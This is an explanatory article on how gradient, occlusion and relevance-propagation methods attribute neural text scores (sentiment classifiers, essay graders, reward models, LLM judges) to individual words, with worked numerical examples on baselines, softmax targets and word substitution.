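# Gradients, occlusion and attention as explanations of neural text scores

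## What a text scorer computes and what an attribution claims

A text scorer is a neural network that reads a text and returns a number or a class label. Schools use text scorers to grade essays, websites use them to find abusive comments, and AI developers use them to steer the training of language models. The output comes without reasons, but feature attribution methods supply something like an explanation by giving each word a number for how much it contributed to the output. Software usually displays these numbers as coloured highlights. Gradient methods calculate the numbers by differentiating the score, occlusion methods remove words and rerun the scorer, and attention methods take them from weights that the network computes while producing the score. Since the late 2010s, researchers have disputed whether the highlights accurately describe the network.

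### From a review to a score

A scorer given the review "The plot drags but the acting is superb" first cuts it into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. A tokenizer might split "drags" into "drag" and "s" and keep the other words whole, so that eight words become nine tokens. The scorer then looks up an embedding for each token, a vector of hundreds or thousands of numbers learned in training.

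The vectors then pass through a stack of transformer layers. In each layer, an attention step adds a weighted mixture of information from other tokens to every token's vector, and a small network transforms each vector separately. After a few layers, the vector at the position of "superb" also carries information about "acting" and "but". The scorer then condenses all the vectors into one pooled vector by averaging them or by taking the vector at a single position, such as a special marker at the start of the text. Finally, a linear head multiplies each entry of the pooled vector by a learned weight, sums the products and adds a constant.

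In a regression scorer, that sum is the score, such as 3.6 stars. A classifier has one set of weights per class, so its head gives one sum, called a logit, for each class. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities by raising *e* to the power of each logit and dividing each result by the total of the results.

Many of the older studies used a simpler network. Bastings and Filippova (2020) describe the typical one in *The elephant in the interpretability room*. A recurrent network reads the text in both directions, and a single attention mechanism weights the resulting vectors before the classifier's final layer.

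Several kinds of scorer appear in the research. Sentiment classifiers sort reviews into positive and negative, and hate-speech classifiers sort posts into hateful and acceptable. Essay scorers predict the grade a human marker would give. Translation quality estimators predict how good a translation is without comparing it to a reference translation. Reward models, which developers fit to human choices between pairs of answers, return a number that guides the training of a language model. A general-purpose language model can also score text without a special head if it is prompted for a rating.

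### Which number to explain

An attribution explains one number, which someone has to choose. A regression scorer has only one output, but someone must still choose a reference value to compare it with, as Letzgus, Wagner and colleagues (2021) showed in *Toward Explainable AI for Regression Models*. A classifier has a natural reference value in its decision threshold, but a predicted price or grade does not. Their example is an auction in which one bidder offers 1,100 and another 900. If the selling price is measured from zero, the two bidders share the credit for it about equally. If the seller would not have sold below 1,000, all the credit for the gain above 1,000 goes to the first bidder. The same plausibly applies to essay grades, where correct spelling may explain why an essay got a 5 rather than a 1 but not why it got a 5 rather than a 4.

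With a classifier, the attribution can target the logit of a class or its probability after softmax, and the two attributions can disagree completely. Suppose the review gets logits of 2 for positive, 1 for neutral and 0 for negative, which makes the probability of positive 0.67. The table gives invented results for deleting one word at a time.

| Word deleted | Logits afterwards (positive, neutral, negative) | Fall in positive logit | Fall in positive probability |
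|---|---|---|---|
| "superb" | 0.5, 1, 0 | 1.5 | 0.36 |
| "but" | 2, 1, 2 | 0 | 0.24 |
| "acting" | 1, 0, −1 | 1 | 0 |

Removing "but" leaves the positive logit unchanged, but the probability of positive falls by a quarter of a point because the negative logit rises. "Acting" raises all three logits equally, so it gets a positive attribution for the logit and zero for the probability.

*Pre or Post-Softmax Scores in Gradient-based Attribution Methods, What is Best?* (Lerma and Lucas, 2023) derives the general rule. The slope of a class's probability equals that probability times the difference between the slope of the class's own logit and the probability-weighted average slope of all the logits. *Reproducibility review of "Why Not Other Classes?"* (Eriksson, Israelsson and Kallhauge, 2025) tests an equivalent formula from a 2022 paper on image classifiers. The formula subtracts the other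 classes' attributions from the class's own, weighting each other class by its share of their total probability. In the review example, the weights are 0.73 for neutral and 0.27 for negative.

Eriksson and colleagues found this difference in experiments on photographs of birds. They kept only the regions that a gradient-based method marked as favouring the runner-up class, and blurred the rest. The runner-up's probability relative to the top class rose from 0.29 to 0.46 when the method was applied to the logit, and to 0.76 when it was applied to the probability. Although the experiments used images, the softmax formula is the same for text.

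Lerma and Lucas generally prefer probabilities, because training fixes the probabilities and leaves the logits partly free. Adding the same amount to every logit changes no prediction, even if that amount depends on the input. *A Vulnerability of Attribution Methods Using Pre-Softmax Scores* (2023) describes an image classifier altered in this way. Its logit heat-maps were badly distorted, while its probabilities and the heat-maps computed from them stayed the same. However, probabilities flatten out near 0 and 1. At a probability of 0.99, their slope is about a hundredth of the slope of the log-odds, the logarithm of the ratio of the probability to its complement. The log-odds cancel any amount common to all logits and do not flatten in this way, so they are a sensible target for explaining why the model favors one class over another.

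Researchers have not settled on whether to attribute the logit or the probability. A survey by Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, takes the logit as the standard target. *Explanations of Large Language Models Explain Language Representations in the Brain* (2025) reports attributions of the logit for gradient methods and of the probability for erasure, so differences between the two sets of results may come from the choice of target rather than the method.

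A prompted language model needs one more step to produce a score. *Human-Residual Steering* (2026) describes the usual method, which applies softmax to only the logits of the permitted rating tokens at the end of the prompt, giving a distribution over ratings. The score can be the most likely rating or the expected rating, which is the sum of each rating times its probability. Wang, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution*, compared the two for four models on two sets of human preferences, and the expected rating picked the preferred answer more accurately in 92 of 120 cases. *TrustJudge* (2025) attributes the loss from using the most likely rating to quite different distributions sharing the same one.

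The expected rating has another advantage for attribution because it changes smoothly with the probabilities. For example, the ratings 1 to 5 might have probabilities 0.05, 0.10, 0.30, 0.35 and 0.20, which become 0.05, 0.15, 0.30, 0.31 and 0.19 when a word is deleted. The most likely rating is still 4, so the word appears to have no effect, but the expected rating falls from 3.55 to 3.44.

In *Judge Circuits Explain Format-Induced Inconsistency in LLM-as-a-Judge*, Feldhus, Baeumel and colleagues (2026) traced which internal components of five models produce a judgment, using the expected rating as their target. They also found that the wording of the request can change the judgment. Gemma-3-12B rated the similarity of two sentences at 3 out of 5, but answered "No" when asked whether the same sentences were similar. Asking the model to reason first also changes the score. Wang and colleagues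 found that written reasoning narrows the distribution of scores. When GPT-4o scored one answer at a time on one of the benchmarks, the average spread fell from 0.103 to 0.039 of the scale. An attribution computed after such reasoning also has to account for words that affect the score through the reasoning the model has written.

### Three questions behind one highlight

An attribution for a text of *n* tokens is a list of *n* numbers, one for each token's contribution to a chosen output. *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks* (Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues, 2017) defines it this way for neural networks in general. Most methods that measure contributions need a baseline, a reference input that represents the absence of the words. For text, the baseline may be an empty string, a row of mask tokens or vectors of zeros. If the review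 scores 3.6 and the baseline scores 2.9, the token attributions from a method that satisfies completeness sum to exactly 0.7.

A reader who sees "superb" in bright green could draw any of three conclusions, each about a different quantity: a small change to the word would move the score a lot, removing the word would lower the score, or the word accounts for a large share of the score.

Ancona and colleagues use an investment example to distinguish sensitivity from contribution. A model predicts capital in ten years as 1.05 times one investment plus 10 times another. An extra dollar in the second investment adds far more capital, so the output is more sensitive to it. But if someone put 100,000 dollars into the first and 1,000 into the second, the first would contribute 105,000 dollars of the final capital and the second 10,000. The two measures rank the investments differently even in this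 simple linear model. *Investigating the fidelity of explainable artificial intelligence methods* (2022) points out that their units also differ, since sensitivity is measured in units of output per unit of input and contribution in units of output. Sensitivity is particularly odd for text because a tiny step in embedding space usually lands on a vector that doesn't correspond to any word.

In the money example, removal and contribution give the same answer because the model is linear. They give different answers when the effects of words overlap. An example is a review containing both "superb" and "enjoyable", with a scorer that gives 1 point for "superb" and half a point for "enjoyable" but caps the total at 1.

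| Word | Effect of a small change | Drop if the word goes | Share of the score |
|---|---|---|---|
| "superb" | 0 | 0.5 | 0.75 |
| "enjoyable" | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |

The cap makes the score flat, so small changes don't affect it. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (2017), which introduced integrated gradients, uses the same kind of flat spot to show that a plain gradient can be zero for an input that raised the score from 0 to 1. Removing "enjoyable" doesn't change the score either, because "superb" reaches the cap alone. The shares in the last column are Shapley values, which average a word's effect over both orders in which the two words could be added. Integrated gradients, which averages slopes along a path from the baseline, would divide the same point into 0.67 and 0.33, which is also defensible.

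Every number in that table is correct. A highlight that assigns "enjoyable" no effect and one that assigns it a quarter of the credit both describe this scorer accurately, and a reader goes wrong only by mistaking one for the other, which is easy to do. Schuff, Jacovi and colleagues (2022), in *Human Interpretation of Saliency-based Explanation Over Text*, note that people often read highlights causally, expecting a change to a high-scoring word to alter the model's behaviour more than a change to a low-scoring one. Bastings and Filippova class the bare gradient as a measure of sensitivity, and gradient x input and integrated gradients as measures of contribution. *Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization* (2019) proves that no map of values over the inputs can satisfy both a weak form of the local notion and completeness.

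### Faithful and plausible

Even when the question is fixed, an attribution can be good in two unrelated ways. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) calls an explanation faithful if it accurately reflects how the model arrived at its output, and plausible if it convinces people.

They describe an imaginary system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users soon trust the model more when the highlights look sensible, and they make better decisions as a result, even though the highlights have nothing to do with how the model works. Conversely, if a scorer had learned to rate reviews by their commas, a faithful heat-map would highlight the commas and look broken.

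Jacovi and Goldberg conclude that human opinion cannot measure faithfulness, because people who knew how the model worked would not need the explanation. They worry most about explanations that are plausible but unfaithful, such as when a judge uses a program that predicts reoffending and mistakes the parts of the input it highlights for the real basis of its prediction. They also object to treating faithfulness as all or nothing, because every explanation simplifies and so has counterexamples. They think it is more useful to establish how faithful a method is for a given model, task and kind of input.

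Later measurements support the distinction. *Evaluating Saliency Methods for Neural Language Models* (2021) reports cases where plausibility is high but faithfulness is low, and cases of the reverse. Zaman and Belinkov (2022), in *A Multilingual Perspective Towards the Evaluation of Attribution Methods*, ranked eight methods on both qualities and found that the top methods differed between the two.

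### From vectors to tokens to words

Gradient methods produce one value for every entry of every token's embedding, so the researcher has to collapse these values twice to get one value per word.

The first step turns the entries into a token value. Adding them up keeps the sign, so a token can count against the score. Taking the mean only rescales the sum, while taking the length of the vector (the L2 norm) discards the sign. Zaman and Belinkov compared the mean and the length using models that judged whether one sentence follows from another, in English and four other languages. They treated an attribution as more faithful if matching words in a sentence and its translation got similar values. For gradient x input, the average correlation was 0.06 with the mean and 0.72 with the length. This change alone moved the method from near the bottom of their comparison to the top. The result suggests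 that attributions for the two versions of a sentence were similar in how strongly each word was involved, but hardly at all in direction. However, lengths might correlate across languages for trivial reasons, such as function words getting small values everywhere.

The second step merges the tokens of a split word. A common rule takes the maximum, as in *Re-Examining Human Annotations for Interpretable NLP* (2022) and *Learning to Explain* (2026). This suits values that are never negative, but with signed values it can give a word the wrong sign. If "drag" gets −0.5 and "s" gets +0.2, the maximum gives "drags" +0.2, as if the word had helped the review. Adding gives −0.3 and preserves completeness. In *DePass* (2025), the raw token values sum exactly to the output logit, and adding the values of pieces such as "Catal" and "onia" keeps that total intact. Adding unsigned values, however, inflates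 the totals of split words, since a word that the tokenizer cuts into four pieces gets the sum of four values while a common word gets only one. Occlusion can avoid the merging step by removing all the pieces of a word together.

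## Gradient methods

A gradient method treats the score as a function of the token embeddings and calculates how steeply the score rises or falls as each embedding changes. It does this with backpropagation, which is also used to train the network. A forward pass computes the score, and one backward pass then computes the slope of the score with respect to every entry of every embedding, so the number of passes does not depend on the length of the text. Gradient methods differ in how they use the slopes and in how many inputs they calculate them for.

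### From pixels to words

The technique came to text from image recognition. In *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013) started from a linear classifier, where the size of a pixel's weight shows how much the pixel matters. A deep network is not linear, but a linear function approximates it near any one image, and that function's weights are the slopes of the class score with respect to the pixels. The researchers scored each pixel by the absolute value of its slope, taking the largest of the three colour channels. The resulting maps could roughly locate objects, although the network had learned from image labels alone. Boxes derived from the maps had an error rate of 46.4% in a 2013 object localisation contest, against 29.9% for the winner.

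Li, Chen and colleagues (2015), in *Visualizing and Understanding Neural Models in NLP*, applied the same calculation to three recurrent networks that classified sentences from film reviews by sentiment. For "I hate the movie", all three networks had their steepest slopes at "hate". For "I hate the movie though the plot is interesting", the simplest network had steep slopes only in the second clause, yet it correctly classified the sentence as very negative. Given "though the plot is interesting" alone, the same network confidently classified it as positive. The first clause must therefore have decided the result, even though its slopes were small. Li and colleagues concluded that when a network is highly non-linear, slopes may only roughly approximate what each word contributes.

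### Gradient norm and gradient x input

Let *f* be the score and *xᵢ* the embedding of token *i*. The gradient norm is the length of the vector of slopes:

‖∂*f*/∂*xᵢ*‖

The norm is unsigned, whereas gradient x input multiplies each slope by the matching entry of the embedding and adds up the products, which keeps the sign:

(∂*f*/∂*xᵢ*) · *xᵢ*

Both cost one forward and one backward pass. The invented example below uses embeddings with only two entries.

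| Token | Embedding | Slopes | Gradient norm | Gradient x input |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "drags" | (2, −1) | (−0.6, 0.8) | 1 | −2.0 |
| "the" | (0.1, 0.1) | (0.6, 0.8) | 1 | 0.14 |
| "plot" | (4, −3) | (0.6, 0.8) | 1 | 0 |

The score is equally sensitive to all three tokens, so their gradient norms are the same. Gradient x input gives "drags" a large negative value and "the" a small positive one. "Plot" gets zero because one of its two entries raises the score by as much as the other lowers it.

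In a linear scorer, gradient x input equals the fall in the score when zeros replace the embedding. In any other scorer, it only estimates that fall from the slope at a single point. *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences* (Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje, 2017) notes that the method has an implicit baseline of zeros. The paper also shows how far off the estimate can be, using a unit that outputs zero until its input passes 10 and then outputs the excess. At an input of 10.01, the output is 0.01, but gradient x input assigns the input 10.01. The remaining −10 comes from the unit's constant term and is not assigned to any word. At an input of 9.99, the attribution is zero. Many networks consist largely of units with such thresholds, so a slight change to a text can change the attributions sharply.

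Researchers disagree on whether to keep the sign. Unsigned lengths did better in Zaman and Belinkov's cross-lingual test, but *Evaluating Saliency Methods for Neural Language Models* reports that the gradient norm did much worse than the signed product in a preliminary study. The task there was to find the nouns that make a verb singular or plural. The sign probably matters more in that test because singular and plural nouns push the prediction in opposite directions, and an unsigned value doesn't show the direction.

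### SmoothGrad

Gradients can also fluctuate sharply between inputs that look identical to a person. *SmoothGrad* (Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues, 2017) addresses this by averaging the gradient maps of *n* copies of the input, each with random noise added, which takes *n* forward and *n* backward passes. In the paper's image experiments, noise of 10 to 20% of the range of pixel values gave the clearest maps, and using more than 50 copies made little visible difference. Smilkov and colleagues had no correct maps to compare against and judged the results by eye, so they showed that the maps look cleaner but not that they are more faithful.

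For text, SmoothGrad adds noise to the embeddings. *Evaluating Saliency Methods for Neural Language Models* tested this with 30 noisy copies per sentence. The networks it tested had a final layer that predicted whether the next verb should be singular or plural, and an attribution passed if the noun with the highest value agreed with the prediction. On sentences from a standard English corpus, a transformer's attributions passed 55% of the time with the plain gradient, 84% with SmoothGrad and 73% with integrated gradients. For an LSTM, a type of recurrent network, the figures were 45%, 78% and 82%. Choosing a noun at random would pass about half the time, so the plain gradient did little or no better than chance. The test assumes that the networks rely on the agreeing nouns, which is plausible for grammar but not certain.

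### Integrated gradients

Averaging over nearby inputs cannot help when the score is flat over a wide area. A toy scorer makes this clear:

*f*(*a*, *b*) = min(1, *a* + *b*)

Here *a* and *b* stand for two words, each strong enough to bring the score to its maximum alone. Shrikumar and colleagues use a small network of this kind. When *a* = *b* = 1, the sum is 2 and the score is saturated. The score is flat there, as in the capped review scorer described earlier, so the gradient norm and gradient x input are both zero. SmoothGrad hardly changes this, because noise with a standard deviation of 0.15 on each word almost never brings the sum below 1.

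Integrated gradients measures the slopes along the whole route from a baseline *b* to the input *x*. For each entry of an embedding, the attribution is

(*xᵢ* − *bᵢ*) × ∫₀¹ ∂*f*/∂*xᵢ* (*b* + *α*(*x* − *b*)) d*α*

The software takes *m* evenly spaced points on the straight line between baseline and input, computes the gradient at each point, averages the gradients, and multiplies the average by the difference between input and baseline. It then sums the products over the entries of each token's embedding to get that token's attribution.

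In the toy scorer with baseline (0, 0), the points on the line are (*α*, *α*) and the score there is min(1, 2*α*). The slope for each word is 1 until *α* reaches 0.5 and 0 afterwards, so it averages 0.5. Each word moves from 0 to 1, so its attribution is 0.5 × 1 = 0.5.

The two attributions add up to 1, the score of the input minus that of the baseline, as completeness requires. Integrated gradients has this property for almost any network because of the fundamental theorem of calculus. At each point on the line, the rate at which the score rises is the sum, over all the entries, of the score's slope with respect to the entry times the entry's total change from baseline to input. Adding up those rates along the line gives the total rise in the score.

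Completeness can also be used to check the calculation, which is approximate because it uses a finite number of points. With 5 points on the line, the toy attributions are 0.4 each and sum to 0.8. With 25 points they sum to 0.96, and with 101 points to 0.99. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* recommends adding points until the attributions sum to roughly the difference in score between the input and the baseline, and reports that 20 to 300 points are usually enough to come within 5%. A translation system needed 100 to 1,000. Each point requires a forward and a backward pass, so integrated gradients with 100 points takes about 100 times as much computation as gradient x input.

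Attributions can add up to the correct total even when the individual values are wrong. Letzgus and colleagues point out that simple rescaling can make the output of any attribution method add up to the right number. Paths other than the straight line from the baseline to the input also satisfy completeness, but they divide the credit differently. In the toy example, a path that raises *a* from 0 to 1 before raising *b* gives all the credit to the first word. The main argument for the straight line is that it treats the two words alike. However, Sarpong and Commey note that each set of axioms that singles out integrated gradients fixes the class of methods and the path in advance.

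Even the straight-line path can divide credit between inputs oddly. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* considers a function that returns the smaller of two inputs, with inputs of 1 and 3 and a baseline of zeros. The first input is smaller all along the path, so it gets the full credit of 1. Shapley values give each input half, because raising either one alone from zero would leave the output at zero. The paper calls the choice between these answers somewhat subjective.

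The same paper applied the method to a network that predicts what type of answer a question calls for. Most of the highlighted phrases were sensible, such as "how many" for questions that call for a number. But the method also showed that the network treated the name "Charles" as a sign of a yes-or-no question, an accidental pattern that a developer would want to remove.

### Choosing a baseline

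The baseline affects every value that integrated gradients produces. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* recommends one that has a score near zero and contains no signal. The second condition is needed because an imperceptible change to a photograph can bring a classifier's score for "elephant" to zero while leaving the whole picture in place. For images, the paper uses a black picture. For text, it uses a vector of zeros for every token, on the grounds that unimportant words tend to end up with short vectors in training. It acknowledges that a row of zero vectors is not a valid text.

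Two other common choices are the embedding of the padding token, which fills up short texts so that all texts in a batch have the same length, and the embedding of the mask token, which stands for a hidden word in some kinds of training. The choice can change the sign of an attribution. Suppose a scorer adds up one number per token: 2.0 for "superb", 0.3 for "fine", 0.5 for the mask token and −0.1 for the padding token.

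| Baseline | Score of the baseline | "superb" | "fine" | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero vectors | 0 | 2.0 | 0.3 | 2.3 |
| Mask tokens | 1.0 | 1.5 | −0.2 | 1.3 |
| Padding tokens | −0.2 | 2.1 | 0.4 | 2.5 |

All three rows satisfy completeness. "Fine" raises the score compared with nothing but lowers it compared with a mask token, so a highlight could show it in green or red.

*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail et al., 2026) argues that a mask token is a meaningful baseline only for a model trained on masked text. The paper's model, Steerling-8B, learned to restore masked words in texts with anything from none to all of the words masked, so its mask embedding came to represent missing information. Most language models learn to predict the next token instead. Zero vectors and padding tokens are out-of-distribution inputs for them, so the resulting score may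 reflect how the model handles unfamiliar input rather than the absence of words.

The argument is reasonable, but it comes from a company arguing for its own model and does not rest on a measured comparison of baselines. It also justifies only the starting point of the path, because integrated gradients also uses vectors partway between a mask token and a word, and each position in training held one or the other. The argument is weaker for scorers built on BERT, a widely used text network. BERT also learned from masked text, but only about 15% of the tokens were selected for prediction, so a text made up entirely of mask tokens is unusual input for it.

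Another option is to average the attributions over several baselines. Shrikumar and colleagues did this for DNA sequences, using shuffled copies of each sequence as baselines. They advise choosing a baseline according to the difference the explanation should measure. *Integrated Gradient Correlation* (2024) gives the corresponding form of completeness, in which the attributions with randomly drawn baselines add up to the score minus the mean score of the baselines.

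### Explaining a grade

In regression, the baseline's score may be far from the score the user wants to compare against. Suppose an essay scorer gives an essay 4.2 points, the pass mark is 4.0 and a baseline of zero vectors scores 1.5. The attributions then explain the 2.7 points between the baseline and the essay, while the student wants an explanation of the 0.2 points above the pass mark.

Subtracting the pass mark from the output does not help. The new output is 0.2 for the essay and −2.5 for the baseline, so the gap is still 2.7, and since subtracting a constant changes no slope, every attribution stays the same. The user needs a baseline text that scores 4.0. For example, an earlier draft of the essay might have scored exactly 4.0. If the scorer adds up points for four passages, the two baselines give these attributions:

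| Passage | Compared with zero vectors | Compared with the draft |
|---|---|---|
| Opening | 0.9 | 0 |
| Evidence | 1.2 | 0 |
| Counter-argument | 0.9 | 0.3 |
| Ending | −0.3 | −0.1 |
| Total | 2.7 | 0.2 |

The evidence is the most important passage in the first column, but it is irrelevant in the second because it was equally good in the draft. Although both columns are correct, only the second explains why the essay scored above the pass mark.

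Suitable drafts seldom exist, and many different texts could score 4.0. Letzgus and colleagues warn that picking one of them can bias the explanation. Averaging over several reduces the bias but takes more computation. Integrated gradients also pairs the tokens of the two texts by position, and two unrelated essays have no natural pairing. A third option keeps the original baseline but sets the output to zero wherever the score is below the reference value. In the essay example, only the part of the path where the score exceeds 4.0 counts. This works when the reference value lies between the baseline's score and the essay's, although the artificial kink at the reference value may add some bias.

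Regression gives attributions a useful unit. With a complete method, an attribution of 0.3 means 0.3 grade points, whereas attributions of a classifier's logit have no everyday unit.

Attribution methods can disagree even when they use the same reference value. In the auction described earlier, with bids of 1,100 and 900 and the price measured from zero, Shapley values assign 650 to the first bidder and 450 to the second. Integrated gradients assigns them 1,100 and 0, because the first bid stays higher as both rise proportionally from zero.

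### Layer-wise relevance propagation

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) also works backwards from the output, but it passes down shares of the score instead of slopes. The score is the initial amount of "relevance", and each unit divides the relevance it receives among its inputs in proportion to what they contributed to its value. If two inputs contributed 3 and 1 to a unit that has 2 points of relevance, they get 1.5 and 0.5. For a linear layer, the formula is

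*Rᵢ* = Σⱼ [*xᵢwᵢⱼ* / (Σₖ *xₖwₖⱼ* + *ε*)] × *Rⱼ*

where *xᵢ* is the value of input *i*, *wᵢⱼ* is the weight connecting it to unit *j*, and *Rⱼ* is the relevance of that unit. The small number *ε*, which takes the sign of the sum beside it, prevents division by zero. The whole procedure takes one forward and one backward pass, but a programmer has to write a rule for each type of layer.

The basic version of LRP is closely related to gradient x input, and *Not Just a Black Box* (2016) shows that the two are equivalent when every unit's response is piecewise linear. LRP can therefore fail on saturated scores as well. For example, a network can compute the toy scorer as 1 − *h*, where *h* = max(0, 1 − *a* − *b*). When both words are 1, *h* is 0 and the output comes entirely from the constant 1, so the words get no relevance.

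DeepLIFT, introduced by Shrikumar and colleagues, avoids this by comparing each unit's value on the input with its value on a baseline. Between the baseline and the input, *h* falls from 1 to 0 and the output rises by 1. DeepLIFT passes that rise back through *h* and gives each word 0.5, which matches integrated gradients but takes only one backward pass. Another variant of LRP gives extra weight to positive connections, which Letzgus and colleagues say makes the values less noisy and closer to Shapley values.

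Transformers need an additional rule for the attention step, in which the network computes a query, a key and a value vector for each token. It multiplies one token's query by every token's key to get a logit for each, and softmax turns the logits into attention weights. The output is the sum of the values, each multiplied by its weight. A token can thus influence the output through its value, which enters the sum, and through its key, which affects how much weight each value gets.

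*When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* (You, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) compares two rules for passing relevance back through attention. CP-LRP (Ali and colleagues, 2022) treats the attention weights as constants, so all the relevance goes to the values, in proportion to weight times value, and none goes to the queries and keys. AttnLRP (Achtibat and colleagues, 2024) gives half of each share to the value and half to the attention weight. It then passes the weights' half back through the softmax to the logits and divides each logit's relevance equally between the query and the key.

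In the following example, two tokens have scalar values of 1 and 2. Their logits are 1.39 and 0, which give weights of 0.8 and 0.2. The output is 1.2, and the relevance passed back from the layer above is also 1.2.

| | First token | Second token |
|---|---|---|
| Weight times value | 0.8 | 0.4 |
| CP-LRP: relevance of the value | 0.8 | 0.4 |
| AttnLRP: relevance of the value | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| AttnLRP: relevance of the weight | 0.4 | 0.2 |
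| AttnLRP: relevance of the logit | −0.11 | 0 |

The negative entry arises because the weights must sum to 1. Raising the first token's logit would shift weight away from the second token, which has the larger value, and so lower the output. AttnLRP multiplies this negative slope by the logit, much as gradient x input would, and then halves the result. The second token's logit is zero, so its relevance is also zero. Of the 0.6 assigned to the weights, the logits together receive −0.11, and the rest goes to the constant term of the linear approximation to the softmax.

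AttnLRP thus covers a form of influence that CP-LRP ignores, but its values are not always closer than CP-LRP's to the effect of removing words. You et al. found that CP-LRP agreed better with leave-one-out occlusion on BERT sentiment classifiers, although AttnLRP does better on tests that delete or insert many words in order of importance. Holding the attention weights constant, as CP-LRP does, helped most in the middle and late layers, while AttnLRP's rule sometimes worked better in the early ones.

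## Occlusion: removing or replacing words

Occlusion measures a word's contribution by changing the text and running the scorer again. In its simplest form, leave-one-out occlusion, the attribution of word *i* is

*f*(*x*) − *f*(*x* without word *i*)

where *f*(*x*) is the score of the full text. A positive value means that the score falls when the word goes. The method needs only inputs and outputs, so it also works on a scorer whose internals are secret. It takes one run for the full text and one more for each word. A 500-word essay therefore takes 501 runs, far more computation than gradient x input needs.

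Li, Monroe and Jurafsky (2016), in *Understanding Neural Networks through Representation Erasure*, applied the idea to three recurrent networks that sorted film reviews into five sentiment classes. They scored each word by how much removing it worsened the log-likelihood of the correct class, relative to the original log-likelihood. "Masterpiece" scored 104 in the most accurate network and 3.3 in the simplest, and they concluded that the better networks respond more strongly to sentiment words. Part of that gap may arise because dividing by the original log-likelihood produces very large scores when a network is confident. If erasing a word lowers the probability of the correct class to 0.37, the word scores about 98 if the original probability was 0.99, but only 1.8 if it was 0.7.

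Some words got negative values, meaning that the network did better without them. One was "revelatory" in the negative review "flat, but with a revelatory performance by michelle williams". Another was "bonehead" in a review that praised "the smartest bonehead comedy of the summer". Li and colleagues used these words to identify sources of error, such as irony or a sentiment word that describes the plot rather than the film.

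It is not always clear whether a strange value is an error of the network or of the method. Wallace, Feng and Boyd-Graber (2018), in *Interpreting Neural Networks With Nearest Neighbors*, wrote 66 positive review sentences with phrases like "terribly impressive". Leave-one-out gave "terribly" an average rank of 1.68, where 1 is the most negative word in the sentence, although it only means "very" there. They attributed this to the network's probabilities, which measure its certainty poorly. When they replaced the probability with the share of similar training examples that belonged to the predicted class, the average rank became 7.9. The new ranking looks more sensible to a person, but it explains a different output. The network may not have learned the idiom, in which case the original ranking was correct.

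### What to put in the gap

The formula doesn't specify what a text "without" a word is. The software can delete the word or replace it with a mask token, a padding token or another word. Each choice changes something besides the word, and that change may also affect the score.

Deleting a word also shortens the text, which can change the score by itself. Suppose a scorer gives "superb" 4 points, "drags" −2 and all other words 0, then averages over the words. "The plot drags but the acting is superb" scores 2/8, or 0.25. Deleting "plot" leaves seven words and raises the average to about 0.29, so "plot" gets an attribution of −0.04 even though the scorer gives it 0 points. Replacing "plot" with another token that gets 0 points keeps the score at 0.25, so "plot" gets an attribution of 0.

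| Change | What the difference measures | Length and position | Grammar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deletion | The full text against a shorter one | The text shrinks and later words move forward | Often wrong |
| Mask token | The word against a hidden word | No change | A gap, familiar only to networks that learned from masked text |
| Padding token | The word against filler | No change | Filler in mid-sentence, where training texts rarely have any |
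| Likely substitutes | The word against others that fit the context | Little or no change | Mostly correct |

*Considering Likelihood in NLP Classification Explanations with Occlusion and Language Modeling* (Harbecke and Alt, 2020) illustrates the problem of grammar with an imaginary classifier that treats ungrammatical text as negative. It correctly classifies "It's a masterpiece" as positive. But deleting a word often makes the sentence ungrammatical, and the classifier then labels it negative, so many words seem to carry positive sentiment. Deleting words from a negative review doesn't change its classification, so no word seems to matter.

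*Interpretation of NLP models through input marginalization* (Kim, Yi and colleagues, 2020) describes a trained network that gave "It's also, clearly, great fun" a 0.979 probability of being positive. Replacing the second comma with a padding token lowered the probability to 0.890, which gives the comma an attribution of 0.089. Kim and colleagues attribute such results to out-of-distribution input, since networks tend to be less confident about texts unlike those in their training data.

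The padding token did lower this network's output, and Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021), in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, agree that only the replacement caused the drop. They object because people expect an attribution to show what the network learned from its data. They imagine a network trained to classify single words by sentiment. Each attribution is the word's score minus the score of a mask token. The training data contained no mask tokens, so the mask token's score depends largely on the network's starting weights and the settings of the training run.

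Their remedy is to add copies of the training texts with most words removed at random, so that the network learns to respond to gaps. This lowered accuracy on complete texts by 0.7 points on average across six datasets, and raised accuracy on texts with missing words by up to 22.9 points. *Faithfulness Measurable Masked Language Models* (2023) also calculates leave-one-out values on a network that supports masked input. This kind of training is more useful for building a new scorer than for explaining one already in use, because retraining produces a different scorer whose attributions may not apply to the old one.

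The problem may also be small when only one word is missing. In *Double Trouble*, Pham, Bui and colleagues (2021) deleted single words from the inputs of BERT classifiers for three tasks, and accuracy fell by 1.1 to 4.9 points. However, accuracy changes only when predicted labels change. In Kim and colleagues' example, using the padding token left the label unchanged but still gave a comma a noticeable attribution. If a scorer returns grades, even a small shift of this kind would appear in the result.

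### Likely substitutes

Kim and colleagues and Harbecke and Alt independently proposed replacing a word with words that a language model considers likely in that position. The attribution becomes

*f*(*x*) − Σ *p*(*w* | other words) × *f*(*x* with *w* in place of word *i*)

where the sum runs over the possible substitutes *w* and *p* is the probability that the language model gives each one. Both teams used BERT as the language model. Its vocabulary has more than 30,000 tokens, so trying all of them at every position would be far too slow. Kim and colleagues skipped tokens with a probability below 1 in 100,000, and Harbecke and Alt drew 100 samples per word. In the example with the comma, the substitute "a" leaves the probability of positive at 0.977. "Not" lowers it to 0.457, but "not" has a probability of only 0.002 in that position and hardly affects the average.

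Substitution can give considerably different results from deletion because it compares a word with its likely alternatives. Harbecke and Alt's classifier correctly labelled "forced, familiar and thoroughly condescending" as negative. "Forced" got a high value only with substitution, because replacing it with words such as "warm", "beautiful" and "sweet" switched the label to positive, although "cold" and "old" did not. Deleting "forced" had less effect because "condescending" remained and no positive word was added.

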